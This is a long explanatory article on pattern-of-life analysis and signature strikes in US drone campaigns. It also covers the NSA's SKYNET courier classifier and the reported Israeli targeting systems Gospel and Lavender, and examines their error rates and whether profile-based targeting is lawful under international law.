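# Pattern-of-life analysis and signature strikes in critiques of AI targeting

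## How US drone campaigns came to target people by their behaviour

In pattern-of-life analysis, analysts try to infer a person's role or routine from movements, contacts and habits recorded over time, such as where they sleep, whom they visit and which car they drive. The information comes from drone cameras, phone intercepts and informants. In the 2000s, US special operations forces built much of their campaign against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan on this method. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later used it in Pakistan as the basis for signature strikes, which are attacks on people whose behaviour fits a profile of militants but whose identities the attacker has not confirmed.

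Pattern-of-life analysis and signature strikes returned to public debate in 2023 and 2024, when +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army was using software named the Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" to help select and locate targets in Gaza. Critics cited the American drone campaigns as a precedent. Whether the precedent fits depends partly on what the Americans did and how often they made mistakes.

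### One method, two uses

Pattern-of-life analysis can serve two purposes. When an agency already knows whom it wants to kill, analysts can use the person's routine to find out when and where a strike is possible, and when the family is out of the house. They can also use an unidentified man's routine to classify him as a militant. A mistake about a known target's timetable means a missed strike or dead bystanders, but misreading an unidentified man's routine can lead the agency to kill someone who was never an enemy.

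*Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008), the clearest military account of the period, mostly concerns known or suspected insurgents and their networks. It describes how special operations task forces used intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2004 and 2007. Michael Flynn was then director of intelligence at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. The task forces faced what the paper calls a "low-contrast" enemy, one who looks like everybody else until the moment of attack. A drone camera's view is too narrow to search a city for such a person, so the work began with a "start point", usually a tip from an informant or an intercepted signal. Aircraft then watched the place or person this identified around the clock, a practice the paper calls the Unblinking Eye. When the target moved, the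 aircraft followed the vehicle, and analysts noted every location and person visited. They used these links to map the network, and each new node could become another start point.

Pattern-of-life analysis required long surveillance. More than 600 hours of it preceded the 2006 airstrike that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. One recommended practice was to keep three aircraft on a target set, day and night, during the final phase of an operation. Analysts who watched one man for long enough could recognise his gait, his companions and the way he parked.

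Flynn and colleagues also acknowledged the limits of each source. Intercepts can locate a target without revealing who it is, and video "can track but not necessarily identify", so several sources had to be used together. They preferred capture to killing because prisoners, phones and papers provided the next leads. A raid also soon gives the raiders a chance to learn whether they have the wrong man, which is far less likely after a missile strike in territory that no American can visit.

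### Pakistan: from names to signatures

Until 2008, CIA drones in Pakistan could in most cases kill only people named on an approved list. Officials call an attack on a specific, identified person a personality strike. That year the Bush administration secretly widened the CIA's authority to strike, and President Obama kept the change. The New York Times reported part of this in February 2008, when it wrote that a convoy could be a target if it resembled those of militant leaders on the run. David Cloud gave a fuller account in *Rules expand CIA drone use*, published in the Los Angeles Times in May 2010. He reported that the agency could now attack suspected militants whose full identities it did not know, based on "pattern of life" analysis, which used drone video and other evidence about individuals and locations. The campaign grew from a few dozen attacks a year to several a week.

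The people the campaign killed also changed. According to a passage of the same report, preserved in IRE's *CIA drones target unnamed suspects in Pakistan* (2010), the US acknowledged killing more than 500 people since 2008. The CIA had not known the names of the vast majority, or had only fragments of information about them. Reuters (2010) analysed US government data and found that about twelve low-level fighters were killed for every mid-level or senior leader.

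Which behaviour counted as a signature? No administration published a list. In early 2013 the investigative newsroom ProPublica gathered the examples that officials, mostly anonymous, had given reporters over five years. They included:

- assembling a car bomb, or possessing explosives
- training at a militant camp
- travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound
- consorting with known militants
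- riding in a convoy that looked like those of leaders on the run
- getting into pickup trucks with weapons and heading for the Afghan border

These behaviours differ greatly as evidence. Someone building a car bomb is preparing an attack, whoever he is, but a man who visits a compound may be a fighter, a relative or a repairman. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, described the standard in even broader terms, as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40".

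State Department officials also complained that the CIA's criteria were too lax, according to *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with three dozen current and former advisers. One joke was that the agency saw "three guys doing jumping jacks" and concluded it had found a terrorist training camp. Sceptics pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers.

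### A narrower version for Yemen, and a thin record for Somalia

Obama at first refused to allow signature strikes in Yemen. In 2011 the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command asked for them again, and the White House refused, partly because it feared that Yemeni intelligence sources would manipulate the US into hitting people who posed no direct threat to it. In April 2012 it partly relented. Entous, Gorman and Barnes (2012) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the agencies could now strike people whose names they did not know, if the targets' activities made them high-value or they were plotting against American or Western interests. One defence official called this "signature lite". According to the Associated Press (2012), the White House did not allow attacks on groups of foot soldiers, which the CIA sometimes carried out in Pakistan. Officials renamed the Yemen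 attacks Terrorist Attack Disruption Strikes.

A Yemeni intelligence official objected to behavioural profiles, telling Entous and colleagues, "Every Yemeni is armed." An analyst can learn very little from seeing someone carry a rifle in a place where nearly everyone does.

The Times investigation describes a process for approving named targets in Somalia. More than 100 officials met by video every week or so to vet suspects from al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch and from al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group, and the president approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia. Becker and Shane described an authority to strike unnamed targets in Yemen but reported none for Somalia. Because the programme was classified, this is weak evidence that none existed. One participant in the meetings asked a question that would matter in Kabul nine years later: "If I open a gate and you drive through it, am I a facilitator?"

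### The officials' case, and how they counted

Officials defended signature strikes by arguing that conduct can be better evidence than a name. One senior counterterrorism official told Cloud that the targets were "people whose actions over time have made it obvious that they are a threat", and some strikes followed days of surveillance. Officials could also point to results, since a former military official claimed that the CIA killed most of the people on its list without knowing they were there (Common Dreams, 2013). This claim suggests that the profiles did find militant leaders, but it also confirms that the agency often learned only afterwards whom it had killed. Nobody outside government can therefore count signature strikes reliably, because the death of a well-known militant does not show that the CIA was aiming at him.

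US officials claimed that drone strikes in Pakistan caused fewer than 30 civilian casualties between the 2008 expansion and May 2010. In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that nearly a year had passed without one. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that tracked the strikes, gave much higher estimates. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, cites the Bureau's estimate that strikes killed 2,562 to 3,325 people in Pakistan from June 2004 to mid-September 2012, including 474 to 881 civilians. These figures cannot be compared directly with the official ones because they cover different periods, and the Columbia Human Rights Clinic warned that such tallies repeat the flaws of the news stories they are based on. Even so, the gap is hard to explain by the difference in dates alone.

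Who counted as a civilian may be part of the explanation. Becker and Shane reported that the government in effect treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Officials called this simple logic, arguing that al-Qaeda was secretive and paranoid and that innocent neighbours did not hitch rides with its gunmen. When ProPublica asked about the rule, an administration official said the Times report was "not wrong", but gave the narrower example of men in a house where the US knew people were making explosives or plotting an attack. It remained unclear whether the rule covered every covert strike or only the CIA's.

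Even the narrower rule makes a profile's accuracy hard to judge. The natural measure is the false-discovery rate, the share of flagged people who are not militants. If the dead count as militants by default, that rate will look close to zero for adult men however bad the profile is. Leaked military documents show a similar habit in a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, where the aim was usually to kill a specific person. The Intercept found that US aircraft killed 155 people over five months, 19 of them the intended targets. The military labelled the other 136 "enemy killed in action". Some may well have been fighters, but the label doesn't show how many.

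### Datta Khel and the hostages

On 17 March 2011, at about 10:45 in the morning, missiles from a US drone hit a gathering of men at Datta Khel in North Waziristan. The men were holding a jirga, a traditional assembly for settling disputes, over a chromite mine. The tracking group Airwars has collected the competing accounts of who died:

| Source | Figure |
|---|---|
| Internal record of the Pakistani local authorities | 41 dead, all feared to be local tribesmen |
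| Local farmer interviewed by the Associated Press | 42 caskets at the funeral |
| Taliban sources, shortly after the strike | 26 dead, 12 of them Taliban |
| Associated Press field research, 2012 | four attendees who appeared to be Taliban |
| US officials | about half the villagers' total, all militants |

Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a reconstruction from satellite images and witness statements, reports at least 43 civilian deaths.

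An anonymous US official later justified the attack as a signature strike, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Another official described the dead as heavily armed men who had all "acted in a manner consistent with" militants linked to al-Qaeda. At least some of the guns had an innocent explanation. Members of the Khassadars, an armed police force managed by the government, were attending because the government had become involved in the dispute. The Pakistani army's commander in the area said the army had known about the meeting for ten days.

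The jirga at Datta Khel had already met the day before the strike, and Forensic Architecture argues that the drones over the town must have seen it, so it is not clear that more surveillance would have helped. Faulty analysis may not fully explain the strike, either. Airwars cites reports that the US ambassador tried to stop it and that the CIA's chief overruled him, and an American official reportedly called the attack retaliation for Pakistan's jailing of a CIA contractor. If these reports are right, the strike is weaker evidence about targeting people by their behaviour than critics tend to assume.

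The January 2015 strike is clearer evidence, because the CIA seems to have read the behaviour correctly and still killed people it did not know were there. Its analysts watched a compound near the Afghan border for weeks and concluded that al-Qaeda was using it and that exactly four people were inside. After the missile struck, the drone feed showed six bodies. The two unexpected dead were al-Qaeda hostages, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. Officials told reporters that this was a signature strike, according to an account in the Portland Press Herald. The attack also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American who was an al-Qaeda leader. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary*, the operation had not specifically targeted him, and the government had no information that he was present.

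Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, defended the analysts. He said they had not hit the wrong compound or an innocent family, and that a higher standard of proof could end such operations. He had a point about the compound, but surveillance from above records the people who come and go, and captors have every reason to keep hostages indoors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim’s family* (2016) that officials later told Lo Porto's relatives everyone had followed procedure. This casts doubt on the procedure, which required "near certainty" of no civilian harm.

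### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The best-documented failure came during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, three days after a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports pointed to another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla pulled up.

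The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer for a California-based aid group. The times are from General Kenneth McKenzie's press briefing, which U.S. Central Command (2021) published. The analysts' reasoning comes largely from *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023). Khan, reporting for the New York Times, obtained 66 pages of the military's first investigation.

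| Time | What the watchers saw | How they read it | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The car stops at the compound and its occupants collect a bag | The expected Corolla at an ISIS-K site | Ahmadi was at his employer's home, picking up a laptop |
| 9:05 to 16:39 | Stops across the city, men getting in and out with bags | An "erratic route" to avoid cameras | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
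| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs | A fit with a report, arriving at about that time, of an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies | They were at a compound with an aid group's office |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the boot with care | Explosives, given the "careful handling and size" | He was taking canisters of water home |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a walled courtyard, a man shuts the gate, someone runs | A staging site and a fellow plotter | He was home, and his children were running to greet him |
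| 16:53 | A large fireball follows the missile | Proof of explosives in the car | A propane tank was the most likely cause |

The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Every observation in the second column was accurate. The failure was in the third, where people interpreted those observations without an algorithm. Bags, jugs and frequent stops are about as likely on an ordinary working day as in a bomb plot, so eight hours of them should have changed nobody's opinion much. The car was also weak evidence, since the white Corolla is reputedly the most common vehicle on Afghan roads. But once the analysts had settled on their first interpretation, each later event seemed to confirm it. Even the 11:19 report, from a separate source, reinforced the mistake because it happened to fit what was on the screen.

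McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed and that his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Both statements can be true. The team had plenty of aircraft by the 2008 standard, but it lacked the days or weeks of observation that would have shown Ahmadi was commuting. McKenzie described the attack as self-defence against an imminent threat, which fell under different rules from planned counterterrorism strikes, so it was not formally a signature strike. But the reasoning was much the same, because the team did not know who the driver was and judged from his movements that he was a threat.

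Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led a separate review. His team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but CBS News reported that nobody watching noticed. Khan confirmed that a CIA drone had also observed children moments before impact.

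The warning about the car may have been right. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) recounts that Said told reporters the military never tracked the Corolla it should have been following. The day after the strike, militants fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from Ahmadi's first stop.

### The boat strikes

In September 2025 US forces began attacking boats that the Trump administration said were smuggling drugs from Latin America. After a classified briefing that October, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said Pentagon officials had told lawmakers that they did not need to identify the people on board before striking, and that a connection to a group the government had designated as terrorist was enough. If so, the attacks resemble signature strikes in that neither requires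 knowing who the targets are. However, the stated test is affiliation, and the public cannot tell how much the military relies on observed behaviour to establish it. The administration says that the US is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that its intelligence ties the boats to them.

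## How software turns surveillance data into suspects and targets

The analysts in Kabul misread one man after watching him for eight hours. Software can compare the habits of millions of people whom nobody is watching, and at that scale even a very low error rate produces thousands of wrong suspects. The best-documented example is SKYNET, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. It used metadata, which covers details of a communication such as who called whom, when and from where, but not its content.

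### SKYNET's search for couriers

Couriers mattered because they could lead to the people they served. According to The Intercept (2015), the CIA found Osama bin Laden partly by tracking a courier through his calling patterns. The Intercept also published two sets of NSA slides about SKYNET, which Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked.

One set, an overview that The Intercept posted in full, shows that the NSA obtained bulk call records from Pakistan's major phone companies. A mobile phone connects to nearby masts, so these records also trace its movements. Analysts could ask who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. The software also picked out phones that:

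- received calls but made none
- changed SIM card or handset unusually often
- went dead frequently
- made overnight trips or visited airports
- shared contacts or travel patterns with other phones

A courier hiding from surveillance might do all this. So might a trader with two SIM cards and an unreliable electricity supply.

The other set, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012 and describes how the agency turned such habits into a score. The agency started with seven examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card, that it attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Its software calculated 80 features for each phone. The simplest method averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average, but a cut-off loose enough to flag half the couriers also flagged at least 20% of ordinary phones.

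The NSA did much better with a random forest. This method builds many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, and scores a phone by combining the trees' results. The researchers trained the classifier on six of the seven courier phones and on ordinary phones, then tested whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this until each courier phone had been left out once. They compared the couriers with 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, assuming that none belonged to a target. With the cut-off set to miss half the couriers, the false-positive rate was 0.18%, or 180 phones in 100,000.

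The researchers then added more examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008%, or eight phones in 100,000.

They also ran the classifier on about 55 million phone identifiers. Of the 500 that scored highest, 21 were already under surveillance, whereas a random draw would have contained fewer than one. But being under surveillance doesn't make someone a courier, and the people listed on the slide included members of Pakistan's spy agency and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist".

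### The journalist at the top of the list

The NSA thought that the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and also notes that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times. He "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda, and letters found in bin Laden's compound suggest that the group's leaders saw him as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with.

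The Intercept pointed out that Zaidan already had a number on a US terrorism watch list, so the government probably suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone. The case is still often described as an algorithm mistaking a reporter for a terrorist. The NSA's researchers seem to have presented his high score as a success. If the suspicion was wrong, the software reproduced the error, and the agreement between the suspicion and the score made both look more reliable.

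Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, argue that the result was not "utterly wrong", because Zaidan was linked to al-Qaeda in the sense that he met its members. Phone records could not show whether he met them to help them or to report on them. More data of the same kind would not have settled the question, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda closely will travel and make calls much as its associates do.

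### Was the test sound?

In 2016 Ars Technica interviewed Patrick Ball, a statistician who led research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball said there were too few known terrorists for the NSA to train and test a model, and that if it used the same records for both, its assessment was worthless. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist* reported the criticism. Ball was milder in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*. He called the random forest a good algorithm but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

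The milder criticism, that the NSA may have tested its classifier on some of the same phones it was trained on, is better supported. The NSA did keep each courier phone out of the training data when testing on that phone, but it is less clear whether it did the same for the 100,000 ordinary phones. If the classifier was trained on those phones as examples of innocent ones, it would have flagged fewer of them than of strangers' phones, and the published false-positive rates would be too low.

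The small number of couriers is a problem either way, because with seven examples, a 50% miss rate depends on where three or four phones fall in the ranking. Hosni and Vulpiani warn of overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the examples instead of what couriers have in common. The NSA's own results give some reason for concern. When the researchers added the extra examples, the false-positive rate fell more than twentyfold, but another measure, based on how high the missing couriers ranked, got slightly worse. Using the extra examples was also partly circular, because analysts had chosen them for travel patterns they already found interesting.

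### Why a tiny error rate produces so many wrong suspects

If the NSA's rates were right, a false-positive rate of 0.18% applied to 55 million phones would give 99,000 wrong flags, and a rate of 0.008% would give 4,400. Hosni and Vulpiani describe the larger figure as the number of Pakistanis who may have been wrongly labelled terrorists, but the slides count phone identifiers, and one person can have several.

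The number of wrong flags matters less than the false-discovery rate, here the share of flagged phones that are not couriers'. This depends on how many couriers there are. If N is the number of phones, n the number of courier phones, f the false-positive rate and h the share of couriers caught, then:

False-discovery rate = f(N − n) / [f(N − n) + hn]

Nobody has published n. The table tries three values, with h at 50% as in the NSA's test.

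| Courier phones among the 55 million | Courier phones flagged | False-discovery rate if f = 0.18% | False-discovery rate if f = 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99.5% | 89.8% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 95.2% | 46.8% |

Couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders were surely rare, so the first row is probably closest to the truth. If so, even the better classifier would wrongly flag about 88 phones for every courier phone it found. This is an example of the base-rate problem, in which almost nobody belongs to a group, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of everyone else produces more false matches than real ones.

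A list like this would still save investigators a great deal of work by narrowing 55 million phones to 4,450 that include half the couriers, and the NSA could choose to look only at the highest scores. The calculation shows that a flag is a poor reason to kill someone, but not that the NSA used flags as a reason to kill.

### No published link to drone strikes

Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Ars Technica used this remark and the leaked slides to suggest that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Nothing published shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a strike.

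The death toll also counts against the strongest version of the claim. Popular Science put the number of people US drones had killed in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far fewer than 99,000, so the government cannot have been attacking everyone above that cut-off. Jim Treinen, a researcher at the security company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that the scores were probably advisory and that he expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". He was guessing, but the NSA's overview slides include a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. Zaidan sued over his presumed place on a US kill list, but a federal judge dismissed his claim because he had offered nothing to connect that list with SKYNET.

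Scores may still have contributed indirectly, if the NSA used them to choose whose phone to monitor next. The agency refused to answer The Intercept's questions about the programme.

### The Gospel: buildings

Reporting on Israel describes three software systems that, according to intelligence officers, fed directly into airstrikes. The systems serve different purposes, but commentators often treat them as one.

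The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends places to bomb. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said that the Gospel's recommendations included the private homes of people suspected of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army acknowledged the system in a statement on 2 November 2023, saying that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace" and improved the quality of intelligence.

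The best-known claim about the software's speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army. Kochavi told the news site Ynet that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the May 2021 fighting "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". He was comparing a wartime rate with the slowest periods of the past. He was also describing the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of hundreds of soldiers that uses AI, so the rate cannot be credited to the software alone.

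Before it had the Gospel, the army struck more than 100 targets a day in the wars of 2008, 2012 and 2014, according to +972's figures, but it lacked a way to replace them. Officers recalled running out of targets of military value after about three weeks in 2014. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the army attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, and it had still not run out after nearly two months. A senior official told the Jerusalem Post that AI had for the first time let the army generate targets faster than it attacked them.

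Speed is a poor measure of target quality. One source from the targets division told +972 that soldiers worked through a checklist with no time to examine a target in depth, and that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, likewise concludes that the evidence suggests the tools were used more for speed than for accuracy. Nobody has published an error rate for the Gospel.

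### Lavender: people

Lavender is closer to SKYNET because it rates people. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, published in April 2024, reported that the army designed the system to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. According to Fortune's summary of the investigation (2024), the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

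Like SKYNET, Lavender learned from known examples and then looked for people who resembled them. Its exact features are not public. Critics usually list membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant, a new phone every few months and frequent changes of address. These examples come from *The Human–Machine Team*, a book about AI in warfare. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes that the book's pseudonymous author turned out to head an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a similar "target machine", but the list is still only a reasonable guess about Lavender. These features would also be poor evidence of militancy in wartime Gaza, since bombing forced most of the population to move house and many people to share phones.

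One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training examples. A classifier trained on such examples will give high scores to other civil defence workers, and those scores will be correct according to the labels it was trained on.

Officers told +972 that the army raised and lowered the score at which a person became a target, and that a lower cut-off brought in police officers and civil defence staff. At its peak the list held 37,000 people. That number therefore depended on how much doubt commanders chose to accept, as well as on what the software found.

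### What a 10% error rate means

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender's list and found that 90% were correctly listed. The army then approved the list for general use, with a check on each name that reportedly took about 20 seconds.

Lavender's 10% error rate doesn't show that it was less accurate than SKYNET, whose rate was 0.18%, because the two figures measure different things. The Israeli staff calculated a false-discovery rate, the share of people flagged by Lavender who were not militants, while the NSA calculated a false-positive rate, the share of ordinary phones that its classifier would flag.

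If Lavender wrongly listed 10% of 37,000 people, that is 3,700 people. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, nearly all of them not militants, so Lavender's false-positive rate would have been roughly 0.16%, almost the same as SKYNET's. The systems' false-discovery rates differ so much because their base rates do. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members, more than one in every hundred Gazans, while the couriers were a handful of people among tens of millions of phones.

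The figure of 3,700 holds only if the sample was representative of the list. A sample drawn when the cut-off was high would understate the errors after the army lowered it, because the added names had lower scores. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. They were reportedly testing for affiliation with Hamas, so they might have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. Some of the accepted errors were people with no link to militants, such as men who shared a name or nickname with one.

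### "Where's Daddy?": the moment to strike

According to The Conversation, "Where's Daddy?" monitored the people whom Lavender had identified and alerted the army when they came home. It was used to time strikes, not to decide who was a militant. American analysts also studied a known target's routine to time a strike, but they could look for an hour when his family was out. Strikes prompted by an alert that the target has just come home tend to happen when his family is there.

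Even when the target is correctly identified, the alert can be out of date. It records his arrival, and he may have left again if the bomb falls hours later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes one of +972's sources on strikes that hit a house when the target was not there. Tracking a phone also locates the target only while he carries it. One officer told +972 that targets sometimes gave their phones to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed whoever had the phone, along with the family around him. Location data could also be imprecise. A source in the 2023 investigation described strikes based on a "wide cellular pinpointing" of the target, often to save the time a more exact fix would have taken.

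Lavender's 10% error rate comes from a sample checked only for whether the names were correct. It does not include strikes that hit a house after the right man had left, and the share of such strikes is unknown.

### How good is the evidence?

The account of Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" comes mainly from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and, according to +972, were directly involved with the systems. Much of the early coverage adds little independent support. +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian before publication, Fortune and The Philadelphia Inquirer summarised +972's article, and Democracy Now! interviewed Yuval Abraham, who wrote it. To analyse Israel's digital tools, Human Rights Watch (2024) drew on a wider range of material, including personal data on Gaza residents that the army had put online, apparently by mistake. That data is better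 evidence that the army holds such information than of how Lavender uses it.

The army denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. The army says Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers may attack.

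The two accounts are partly compatible, since a database can store scores, and an unconfirmed list can still become a list of targets if officers barely check it. But the army's denial that it predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. +972 cites a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which an AI commander from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that found new suspects by their likeness to known militants. The commander said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. The army therefore probably had software of the kind the officers describe. The figures of 37,000 names and a 10% error rate have no comparable support, and the army has published no figures of its own.

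## Whether matching a profile makes someone a lawful target

Lavender was reportedly trained partly on data about civil defence workers. A classifier trained this way can accurately identify the people it was designed to find and still select civilians whom the army has no right to attack. It therefore helps to establish what makes someone a lawful target before asking how accurate a profile is.

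### Whom an army may attack

Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, summarises the targeting rules in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute. Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may aim only at military objectives, combatants, members of organised armed groups and people taking a direct part in the fighting. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, including verifying that the target is not a civilian. Even when the target is lawful, the principle of proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

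Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Neither Israel nor the US has ratified this 1977 treaty. States disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule, and Britain declared that it applies only to substantial doubt. The US Defense Department used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption, but in 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

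Membership of an armed group matters because status-based targeting lets an army attack a member of an enemy force whatever he is doing, even if he is asleep. A civilian who joins in the fighting loses protection only while taking a direct part. In guidance published in 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a narrow test of membership. A person must have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role of taking a direct part in hostilities. Recruiters, financiers and cooks remain civilians under this test, even if they work for the group full-time.

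The broader US test covers anyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group. Its supporters point out that a regular army's cooks are lawful targets, and they see no reason to give irregular forces better protection. Supporters of the ICRC test reply that irregular groups seldom wear uniforms or publish membership rolls, so a loose test will include relatives and sympathisers. A man who cooks for a Hamas battalion is a target under the US test and a civilian under the ICRC's, and data about his movements cannot settle which test is right.

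Outside an armed conflict, membership is not a legal ground for killing someone. Under human rights law, which applies there, a state may use lethal force only when strictly necessary to stop an imminent threat to life, roughly as the police may. *Lethal sterility*, an article on legal justifications for killing, states that killing suspects away from a recognised battlefield without first trying to detain them is a violation. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* argues that states therefore stretch the definition of armed conflict to cover their targeted killings.

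### Which signatures are good enough

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller applied these rules to the American drone campaigns. In a 2013 lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he asked of each signature whether the behaviour would make someone a lawful target and whether the attacker had enough evidence that the person was engaged in it. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both is yes.

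In Heller's analysis, transporting weapons can make someone a lawful target, but merely carrying one cannot. Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity is never enough, because that describes a large share of the people who live there and so cannot overcome the presumption that any one of them is a civilian. Heller also rejected "consorting" with known militants, one of the examples ProPublica collected from officials.

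Facilitating terrorism was harder to classify. Heller thought it could cover guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during fighting, but not recruitment, propaganda, financing, or giving fighters food and lodging. On that reading, whether opening a gate made the official a facilitator, as he had wondered, would depend on what the gate was for.

Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, notes that scholars had paid almost no attention to the legality of signature strikes. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), he concluded that some signature strikes clearly comply with the principle of distinction, while others violate it or depend on evidence that the US was unlikely to have. Proving that someone belongs to an armed group usually takes long surveillance, intercepts and informants, yet the strikes mostly killed lower-level men in places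 where such sources were scarce. Heller also concluded that most of the strikes that are lawful under the law of war would violate human rights law.

One reader of Heller's draft questioned the claim that a single bystander's death makes a strike unlawful under human rights law, since police who accidentally kill a bystander do not necessarily break the law. That objection affects how many strikes fail the human rights test, but not Heller's analysis of the signatures.

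### What a cut-off score could mean

Heller found no agreed international standard for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Schmitt's formula, "reasonable grounds to believe", depends on the circumstances. The law therefore sets no numerical threshold, and it would be wrong to say that a 90% chance is always or never enough.

Lavender's cut-off still fits badly with the rule on doubt. A rating of 80 out of 100 means an 80% chance of being a militant only if about 80% of the people with that rating are militants, and nobody has reported that the army checked this. The reported 90% is an average for the list, which can hide much weaker cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 of the 37,000 people had high scores and that 95% of them were militants. The whole list would then be 90% correct if only about 69% of the other 7,000 were militants. The rule protects each person,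 so the weaker cases need their own justification.

The reason for moving the cut-off also matters. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". An army learns nothing new about a man with a middling score from a shortage of other targets. Schmitt argues that the tempo of battle affects what is reasonable. That could justify a quick decision about a crew preparing to fire a rocket, but it is much harder to apply to a junior operative at home in bed.

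A serious argument for using scores is that human judgement also has an error rate, which armies rarely measure. The same officer said that he trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier whose friend had just been killed. A well-tested score could in principle supply reasonable grounds for treating someone as a lawful target, but the attacker would still have to make any further feasible checks.

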